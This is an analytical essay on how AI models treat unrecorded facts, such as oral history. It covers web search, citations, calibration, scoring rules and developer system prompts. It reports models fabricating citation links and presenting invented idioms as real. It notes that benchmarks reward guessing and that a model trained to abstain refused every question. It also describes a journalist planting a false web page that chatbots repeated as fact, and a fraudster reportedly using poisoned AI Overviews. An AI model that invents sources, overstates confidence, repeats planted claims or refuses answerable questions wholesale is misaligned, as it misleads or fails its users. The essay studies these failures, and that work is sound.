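Accepting a villager's story that the bridge was moved is risky because the villager could be mistaken, or could be repeating a tale that someone invented to explain some old stones upstream. If the model replies "Yes, they moved the bridge", the villager may take this as confirmation, and someone may then put the story into a printed local history. A deferential model will also agree with conflicting accounts. If one family says that the bridge moved after a flood and another says that a landowner moved it to collect tolls, the model will agree with each family in a separate conversation.

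Experiments by Du and colleagues and by Ahdritz and Kleiman measure this kind of risk. Du and colleagues used false versions of facts that the models already knew, while Ahdritz and Kleiman used web-style documents about invented things. The results show that models can accept claims on poor grounds. Neither set of experiments tested oral history, so the results don't show how often models would accept village stories.

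Dismissing the story can be just as wrong. A general preference for institutions gives no reason to reject it, because no institution contradicts the villagers, and a missing page is weak evidence against it when few such events ever get one. Which source deserves more trust also depends on the subject. The trusted sources in the Turkish study included a municipality, and the less trusted ones included a neighbour and a passer-by. The municipality is the better source on tomorrow's water supply, but the neighbour may be the best source on where the bridge stood in her grandmother's day. A model that copied the average Turkish speaker would still hedge more about what she says than about what the municipality says.

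This might be fair caution, or it might be the prejudice that Fricker calls testimonial injustice. To find out, researchers would need to compare a model's trust in such speakers with how often they are right about what they report from memory or tradition, and none of these experiments did so. In the tests by Du and colleagues, every claim was false, so a model that rejected everything a user said would have looked perfect.

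The third reply could be "People in the village say that their grandparents' generation moved the bridge after a flood, and I don't know of a written record." This is accurate whether or not the bridge moved, and a later reader will know whom to ask. But "people say" can sound like doubt, which a model can reduce by giving the grounds it has. "You told me that your grandmother watched the work" gives a reader more information than "some people claim", without presenting her memory as established fact.

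The tests give little or no credit for an answer like this. Du and colleagues accepted only yes or no. In their first task, Ahdritz and Kleiman counted any reply that didn't abstain as an error, and in their second they marked a model wrong if it gave both documents' answers. Those rules make sense for questions with one known answer, but a developer who trained a model to score well under them would teach it to either believe the villagers or ignore them.

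## What web search changes when there is one page or none

A model with web search can look for a written record of the villagers' story before it replies. If the parish website has a page about the bridge, the model may find it and link to it, which gives the user something to check. But an obscure page can drop out at any of several steps before it reaches the user.

### From question to link

The model first has to decide to search and then turn the user's question into a query. If a villager asks about "the old crossing", the model may write a query that doesn't match a page that calls it "Mill Bridge".

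A search engine then ranks the pages it has for that query. Google tells website owners that its AI features use its ordinary ranking systems to fetch pages, so a page that ranks badly in ordinary search is unlikely to reach an AI answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a small system of this kind in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens and put the article's title at the start of each. The title helps because in a passage from the middle of an article, the subject may appear only as "the bridge". For every question, a BM25 word search picked 30 passages, a second program reordered them, and the model received only the top five, so a passage in sixth place had no effect on the answer.

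Search results sometimes have little to do with the query. Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb*, based on 248 million results pages, reports that Google has been giving some automated visitors results for a single word of their query. A search for "easy strawberry jam" returned pages about the television series *Easy*. From 16 September 2026, this affected up to two-fifths of results pages a day. Montti (2026), in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers*, suggests that Google may be trying to deter AI companies from copying its results. Nozzle sells search data, and its figures cover rank trackers (programs that monitor where websites appear in Google), not AI assistants. But an assistant that received such results could wrongly conclude that nobody had written about the subject it searched for.

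The model then reads what it received, and irrelevant text makes this harder. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models several long PDFs when only one contained the answer. Removing the others raised the average answer score of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 53.3 to 66.7 out of 100.

Finally, the model writes an answer, which may mix the retrieved text with its parametric knowledge, and the system attaches links. Wallat and colleagues describe three ways to attach them. Some systems write the answer and then search for a document to go with it. Others retrieve documents, write the answer, and run a separate search for something to cite. In a third kind, the model writes the citations along with the answer. The citation can reflect what the model used only in this third kind, and even then it may not.

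If each of the five steps (query, ranking, reading, answer and link) succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed in only 59% of searches (0.9⁵). So it isn't surprising that search improved one model's answers to LOCALBENCH's non-numerical questions and made another's worse.

A user who gets a link can ask whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it. Researchers have tested each of these separately.

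### Whether the page exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in reply to 100 research questions. A program requested each address. If the page didn't load, the program looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. The researchers called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't:

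hallucinated links = dead links − stale links.

The table shows six of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Dead | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

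Deep research agents run many searches and write long reports. The two agents together hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. Google's agent accounts for this gap. Its rate was almost three times that of the same model with ordinary search, whereas OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than all four OpenAI search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict its agent to addresses it has visited, but they can't see inside the system to check.

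None of the dead links from those four OpenAI search models had an archived copy. This suggests the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results, although each model supplied only about 300 to 400 links.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 gave 168,021 links in reply to experts' questions, and 8.2% were dead. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question, and 8.5% of them were dead, while Gemini gave about 11, and 4.2% were dead. A longer list of links therefore doesn't mean each link is more reliable.

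Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive push those rates up. If a real page disappeared before the archive copied it, the program would count it as hallucinated. This could easily happen to a small parish website.

The researchers then gave the three models from the second test a tool for checking addresses and let them correct their links. On a sample of 435 questions, dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. (A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as hallucinated after the corrections, which doesn't fit the 0.6%.) The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already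 flagged.

The tool checks only whether a page loads, so a model could replace a dead link with a working page about something else and still pass.

### Whether the page supports the claim

To test support, Ma and colleagues asked 20 models 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which averaged 41 pages each. The models had to answer and draw a box around the evidence on the page. The researchers identified the crucial evidence by covering up one element at a time, such as a paragraph or table, and checking whether a strong model could still answer. A response passed if

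Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6).

Ans measures how well the answer matches the correct one, and Rel measures how well the cited evidence supports the answer. Another model scored both from 0 to 5. Rec is the share of the crucial evidence that the boxes matched. A box counted as a match if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the total area the two covered.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, passing 76.0% of the questions. GPT-5.4 had a slightly higher average answer score (87.1 out of 100, against 86.1) but passed only 59.0%. Qwen3.6-Plus had an average answer score of 85.9 but passed only 17.5%.

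A follow-up, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), directly defines the share of correct answers that have bad citations. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and 60 of those cite suitable evidence, the share is 20/80, or 25%. Subtracting 59.0 from 87.1 doesn't give this share for GPT-5.4, because 87.1 is an average mark that includes partial credit.

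Some of the low pass rates may come from difficulty drawing the boxes. Ma and colleagues attribute only 1% to 5% of failures to imprecise boxes and many more to the wrong page or the wrong element. But in their illustrated example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly and drew boxes around blank space or incomplete text, which looks more like an error in the coordinates than choosing the wrong evidence. A chatbot that links to a whole web page doesn't need coordinates, so it might do better, although the user then has to find the right passage. But it could also fail by searching badly, which the models in the study couldn't do because the researchers supplied the documents.

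### Whether the model used the page

A page can support a claim that the model would have made without it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from its weights and then looks for a document that agrees.

In their example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation would be correct but wouldn't explain why the model gave that answer. The model might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

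Wallat and colleagues tested for this kind of word matching in Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They had the model answer real users' questions with citations, then added short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of other documents and asked the questions again. When the model repeated a phrase, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if the model had marked it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

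The results show that one model from 2024 often cited documents because they contained the right words. Wallat and colleagues' summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, is too strong. They planted the phrases to induce such citations, so the figure doesn't describe the model's ordinary citations. The experiment also can't show that the model answered from its weights, because it could have taken the answer from a good document and cited the altered one as well.

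For well-known facts, links alone can't show whether a model used a page because, as Yu and colleagues point out, a model can produce the same text whether it reads a fact or recalls it. Obscure facts can be easier to trace. If a claim appears on only one page, and that page went online yesterday, a model that repeats the claim today must have found it through search. A journalist created a case like this in February 2026 with a false claim.

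### One invented page

Thomas Germain of the BBC spent about 20 minutes writing an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and published it on his own website. He based its ranking on a 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship that didn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the article as fact, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice*. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) adds that Claude reportedly wasn't fooled. Germain also discussed the experiment in an interview with Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

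A link to his article would have passed all three tests because the page existed, it supported the chatbots' answers, and those answers were based on it. The tests check how an answer relates to its source, so they can't detect errors in the source itself.

The search also worked as intended, since it found the page that best matched the question. Presumably nobody else had ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, so there was no better page to find. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, OpenAI's o3 also relied on a bad source when it had nothing better.

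Invented claims like this can harm people. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI alleges a man in Oregon used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he played in the NFL. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* describes another experiment, in which a researcher made up a condition called bixonimania. Several chatbots might then have suggested it to people who complained of sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time.

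In a reported response to Germain's experiment, Google updated its spam policies in May 2026 to mention "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google applies these policies to all web results and can lower a site's ranking or remove the site.

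The trick still worked after the change in wording. On 22 May, an Arabic-language technology site reported that the same experiment had succeeded again that week, this time by getting Google's tools to say that someone was the world's best sandcastle maker (البوابة التقنية's *تحقيق صادم.. روبوتات الذكاء الاصطناعي تقع ضحية التضليل بسهولة* (2026)). PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google has often announced a rule before it had systems that could enforce it widely. Google may have improved its detection since May, and one successful trick doesn't show how often such tricks work.

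Better detection could also exclude local history. An honest account of the bridge on a parish website might look much like Germain's article, a single page on a little-known site with nothing else to confirm it. If Google's systems ignored every claim found on only one page, they would exclude the account of the bridge along with the claim about hot dogs. It is safer for the answer to describe its source. "A journalist's own website ranks him first" lets the reader see who wrote the claim and who gains from it, which Vansina would also have asked about an oral account.

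### Invented sayings

When no page answers a question, a search engine usually still returns the nearest matches, and the model has to recognise that none of them helps. In April 2025, people found that they could easily make Google's AI Overviews fail at this by typing a made-up saying into Google, followed by the word "meaning".

In the best-known example, the AI Overview defined "You can't lick a badger twice" as meaning that nobody can trick the same person a second time (Tangermann, *You Can't Lick a Badger Twice*). Willison (2025), a technology blogger, made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and tried it on Google. The meaning he got back was that someone well-intentioned or harmless can't stop a large, destructive event.

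These explanations are quite good readings of the words, but they wrongly present the phrases as existing idioms. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* attributes this to an assumption that the user was asking about an established phrase. A model can work out what a badger saying might mean without a page about it, so it could have given the same reading and added that it had found no record of anyone using the phrase.

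It would have been wrong to add that no such saying exists, since a family could have used one for generations without writing it down.

Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) described the explanations as very confident and noted that Google labelled the feature experimental. These reports give examples from a single week, so they don't show how often AI Overviews explained invented sayings. They also can't show how the feature behaves now, because Google has since released several generations of Gemini.

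A newly invented saying is a better test than the badger saying, which now appears in several news articles. A search can find pages that explain the joke, so an AI Overview that calls the saying fake may only be repeating them. Tests of unrecorded facts have the same problem, because publishing the test questions creates an online record of those facts.

### What an empty search shows

The earlier calculation about the bridge assumed that false stories never get a web page. Some do, so a fuller version compares how often true and false stories are missing:

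P(true | no page) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

Here π is the probability that the story is true before the search, t is the chance of finding no page if it is true, and f is the chance of finding no page if it is false.

Suppose that π, the probability that a story is true before the search, is 50%. If a true story about a village is missing from the web 95% of the time and a false one 99% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49%. If a true story about a major national event is missing only 2% of the time, and a false one still 99% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%.

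These figures assume that the search always finds a page if one exists. If it finds an existing page only 60% of the time, the chance of finding nothing about a true national event rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98 × 0.6, or about 41%.

| Claim and search | No page found if true | No page found if false | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village story, perfect search | 95% | 99% | 49% |
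| National event, perfect search | 2% | 99% | 2% |
| National event, search that finds 60% of existing pages | 41% | 99% | 29% |

All the numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a model should try more than one query before it treats finding nothing as evidence. Three searches that each found 60% of existing pages, and failed independently, would lower the last figure from 29% to about 8%. In practice, they would often fail for the same reason, for example if all three used a name for the bridge that doesn't appear on the page.

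With the same numbers, finding a page about the village story would change the probability that it is true much more than finding none. A true story has a page 5% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so a page would raise the probability from 50% to 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%. But this holds only if people seldom publish false stories of that kind. Someone who invents a claim to fool a chatbot will certainly publish it, so a page like Germain's should count for much less.

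Finding no record of something is evidence against it only if one would expect a record to exist. An international hot dog championship held in 2026 should have left results, photographs and some local news coverage. A chatbot that searched for the contest itself and found only Germain's article would have had good reason to doubt him. The lack of a web page would be no reason to doubt the villagers' account of a small bridge that moved in their grandparents' time, because few people would expect such a page to exist.

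## How models can state confidence and admit a missing source

When a search finds nothing, a model may be unsure whether the bridge moved and whether anyone recorded the move. It should state these doubts separately in its reply, because a model can be right about a fact without being able to name a document that records it.

### Confidence in a claim and in its source

The confidence a model should state in an answer can differ greatly from the confidence it should state in the source. Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to cite documents about made-up people. It answered about 89% of questions correctly, and when its answer was correct, it cited the right source about 47% of the time. To describe its performance accurately, it would have had to report these two figures separately. A single figure for the whole reply would have been about 42%, the chance that both the answer and the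 source were right, which would have made the answers look much less reliable than they were.

A model can also be more certain of what a source says than of whether it is true. If it has just opened Thomas Germain's article, it can be certain that the page ranks him first at eating hot dogs and still doubt the ranking. A reader who sees "95% confident, according to this article" can't tell whether the 95% refers to the article's contents or to the ranking's accuracy.

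A model asked about the small-town cinema could reply, "I'm fairly sure it closed in 1962, but I can't name a document that gives the date." This leaves open whether such a document exists, which the model cannot determine.

### Getting a confidence figure and scoring it

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can instead check how likely it was to write the answer it gave. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

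All of these figures can mislead. A model may split its probability between "1962", "in 1962" and "the year was 1962", so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the date. When a question is repeated, a consistent mistake can look like knowledge. GPT-4, for example, named the same two authors for an invented textbook in every conversation. Stated percentages depend on how the researcher asks. When Jhang asked OLMo 2 for five estimates instead of one, it gave far fewer extreme probabilities.

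To measure calibration, researchers usually sort claims into groups by stated confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of claims in group b, N is the total number of claims, conf_b is the group's average stated confidence and acc_b is the share of the group that proved right. A score of zero is perfect, but a model can get it without separating true claims from false ones at all.

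The Brier score takes account of that separation too:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. In the earlier example of 100 claims, putting 55% on every claim scores about 0.25, while putting 90% on one half and 20% on the other scores 0.125, although both have a calibration error of zero.

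Kalai and colleagues reprint a 2023 calibration chart for GPT-4 that covers only multiple-choice questions answered with A, B, C or D. Each answer has only one wording, so the chart is weak evidence of how well calibrated GPT-4 is on open questions about rare facts.

More recent results are discouraging. On LOCALBENCH's questions about US counties, the confidence of the most accurate model without search was almost unrelated to whether its answers were correct. The same was true in Ranjan's delayed word test. These results concern how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful to someone deciding which local facts to check than whether the percentages match the success rate. Neither test included the newest models.

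### How marking schemes reward guessing

Training a model to do well on ordinary tests gives it little incentive to admit doubt, even if its confidence figures are good. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the expected score for answering is p, the probability of being right. A random guess at a birthday earns only 1/365 of a point on average, but a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this marking, whatever a test-taker believes about the right answer.

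"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular tests of models, including tests of programming, mathematics and scientific knowledge. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another model scores replies from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance can earn some credit. But WildBench's marking guide suggests that an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair reply containing invented details.

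Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%.)

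AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may be too low for someone writing a village history.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old practice, used in India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the tests that developers already compete on to state a confidence threshold in their instructions, since separate hallucination tests have struggled to gain wide use. They accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a mistake could do, but that this harm varies too much between users for such a penalty to be practical. When the threshold is stated, a single model can do best at any level by answering only when its confidence is high enough.

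A model can also express uncertainty without stating a percentage, by giving a less specific answer. If it puts 40% on 1962 and 85% on "the early 1960s", the vaguer date is the better answer under a threshold of 75%, provided that the marker accepts it.

Thresholds help only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 52.5% of LOCALBENCH's non-numerical questions correctly. If it answered them all with a threshold of 75%, it would average 0.525 − 0.475 × 3 = −0.9 points per question. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, it would score best by declining every question, including the roughly half it could answer. Even with web search, right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

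Kalai and colleagues apply the threshold to answers, but an examiner could also apply it separately to sources. With a threshold of 75%, the model in Khalifa's experiment would average 0.888 − 0.112 × 3 = +0.55 points for an answer and 0.473 − 0.527 × 3 = −1.11 points for naming the source of a correct answer. It would therefore score best by giving the answer and saying that it couldn't name the document.

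### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Developers can build a similar reward into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues did this with two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026). Each model wrote eight replies to a question, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring replies more likely. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r, a value the researchers varied.

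Since answering has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, abstaining pays when

p < (1 + r)/2.

If r is 0.3, the model should abstain whenever it is less than 65% confident. If r is −0.5, it should abstain only when it is less than 25% confident. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining is rarely the better choice.

The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

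| Model and training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Qwen, option offered, no extra training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen, r = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen, r = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen, r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite, option offered, no extra training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite, r = −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
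| Granite, r = 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite, r = 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

When Qwen was trained with the highest reward for abstaining, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. When it did answer, it was right about 82% of the time. Compared with only giving the model the option to abstain, the training reduced wrong answers by 17.0 percentage points and right answers by 17.4 points.

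Whether that is an improvement depends on the marking. Qwen's average score would rise from −0.17 to +0.17 points per question with a threshold of 75%, but fall from 0.65 to 0.48 with right-or-wrong marking. The more cautious model would drop in most published rankings if it were released.

In Jha and colleagues' tests, Qwen lost more than a quarter of its right answers at r = 0.3, and Granite declined every question. At r = −0.25, Qwen made about as many errors as it did with no option to abstain. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that values of r between about −0.25 and 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. The test set also had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

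In another version, the researchers first trained the models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers, which can teach a model how often to abstain but not when. With r at 0.1, Qwen then got 51.0% right and 28.0% wrong. Its error rate was no lower than when it was simply offered the option to abstain, and its share of right answers was about 14 points lower.

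On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite never learned to abstain from the reward alone. Before training, it had answered "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its replies, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. The training did raise its share of right answers from 46.0% to 66.0%. Practice can't help in this way with the villagers' bridge, because a model can't work out what happened there. Every question in these experiments had a known answer, so the results don't show how the trained models would respond to an unrecorded fact.

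### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish the instructions they give their models about uncertainty. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, dates the first system prompts that Anthropic published to 12 July 2024. If a user asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet", the 2024 prompts in Anthropic's *System prompts* required it to end its reply with a reminder that it might hallucinate. Whenever it cited an article, paper or book, it also had to say that it couldn't search a database and that the user should double-check the citation.

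The prompt for Claude 3 Opus was narrower, requiring a warning only when a reply contained many precise details about something obscure, unless those details were likely to appear online many times. The prompt for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku had neither rule. A later prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5 was stricter about references, and the model was instructed to avoid naming particular works on niche topics.

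By late 2025, the prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 contained neither warning. Sonnet 4.5 could search the web, and its prompt included an instruction not to make overconfident claims about search results "or lack thereof". This rule is sensible when a search finds no page about a subject, such as a village bridge.

The prompt dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model to say when it isn't sure that something it recalls is true, and to suggest turning on web search. This advice helps with a fact found on one obscure page, but not with a fact that exists only in speech.

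The published prompts also leave out the versions used in chats with web search turned on, according to the current index page of Anthropic's *System prompts*. Outsiders therefore can't read all of the rules Claude follows when it cites a web page.

*Claude's Constitution*, a statement of broader principles that Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to acknowledge when it doesn't know something and to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that conflicts with an official body's position. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions, including through technically true statements or misleading implications.

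The constitution's honesty section has no separate rule for citations, but citing an invented county history would clearly create a false impression. Saying "I have no record of that" could also mislead the villager if they took it to mean the model had checked every archive.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which covers honesty and factuality among other subjects. The blogger thezvi lists the rules from the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In that list, "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, while "Do not lie" and avoiding factual errors are user-level rules. OpenAI continues to revise the document, so the current rules may differ.

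OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well the company's models follow the Spec as a whole, using 596 short conversations to test 225 parts of it. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. The pass rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

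These overall rates don't show how often the models admit uncertainty or a missing source. The test averaged fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, too few to measure compliance with any single rule precisely. The highest-scoring model also did the marking, and may have favoured its own style of reply. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

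Anthropic's Constitutional Adherence evaluation includes honesty, according to a separate online guide also titled *Claude's Constitution*. But a model could score well on honesty in general and still be weak at citing sources. Audits of fabricated references may not settle whether the 2024 warnings worked either, because a researcher who tested Claude through the API, the interface that programmers use, would have tested it without Anthropic's published prompts.

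### Disclaimers and specific doubts

The warning about citations applied to every work Claude named, whether it was *Hamlet* or an invented pamphlet. A warning like this may remind a new user that models make mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are wrong. If every answer carries the same warning, a reader who sees it still has a 20% chance of looking at a wrong answer. Now suppose that the model warns about 75% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. The chance that an answer with a warning is wrong is

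0.20 × 0.75 / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.10),

or about 65%. For an answer without a warning, it is about 6%. The reader now knows where to spend an afternoon in the archive.

The 2024 rule on obscure subjects came closer to this, since models make more mistakes about rare facts. But it relied on the model to recognise what was obscure. A familiar name can lead a model to answer a question about a detail it never learned, and might also stop it from adding the reminder. The reminder also covered the whole reply, so a reader couldn't tell a reliable town name from a guessed date. A statement such as "I'm sure of the town but not of the year" is shorter than the standard reminder and more useful.

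Too much hedging makes replies longer, and readers who see a warning every time may stop reading it. When a model hedges on well-established facts, users also lose information they could have relied on. Granite is an extreme case, since it avoided every error by not answering any questions.

Anthropic's constitution rejects help that hedges everything, and it treats deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. The Haiku 3.5 prompt required warnings about obscure subjects and citations but limited caveats to one sentence. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that an instruction to keep disclaimers brief was new in the September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The Opus 5 prompt contains the same instruction. A short caveat can still be specific, but a model that simply cuts its caveats may fail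 to tell the reader what it doesn't know.

### A reply about the bridge

If a villager tells a model with web search about the bridge and asks whether the story is true, it could reply:

> The bridge was probably moved. You've told me that people in your village say their grandparents' generation moved it after a flood, and some of them may have heard that from someone who was there. I searched for "Mill Bridge" and "the old crossing" and found no page about a move, but small bridges rarely get one, so I don't give that much weight. I don't know of a written record. If the older families are happy to talk about it, you could ask two of them separately who told them. The parish accounts may also list a payment for timber or stone.

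The reply gives the villagers' testimony as the reason for "probably", so it doesn't present their story as the model's own knowledge. It separately states that the model knows of no written record, names the people most likely to know more, and suggests a kind of evidence that doesn't depend on their memory.

"Probably" is the most debatable word. It commits the model to a view, and a villager who asked for one might reasonably want that, but the story could still be wrong. Readers can see the reason for the judgment, so they can discount the judgment if they disagree. A figure such as 75% would look more precise, but nobody has checked how often a model's estimates about stories like this are right.

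The sentence about searching has to be true, so a model without web search should leave it out and explain that it can't look for a page. When the model suggests asking older families, it shouldn't assume that they owe anyone an answer, since some communities choose to keep certain knowledge private.

A model could also reply, "Yes, they moved the bridge after a flood, but I may hallucinate about obscure topics, so please double-check." This reply includes a warning, but it doesn't mention that the story came from the villager or explain how to check it.

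The villager may want a shorter reply, such as "Probably, since some of the people telling it may have heard it from someone who was there, but I don't know of a written record." This still separates the claim from its source. If the villager hadn't told the story, the model could say that it doesn't know and suggest asking people whose families have lived there a long time.
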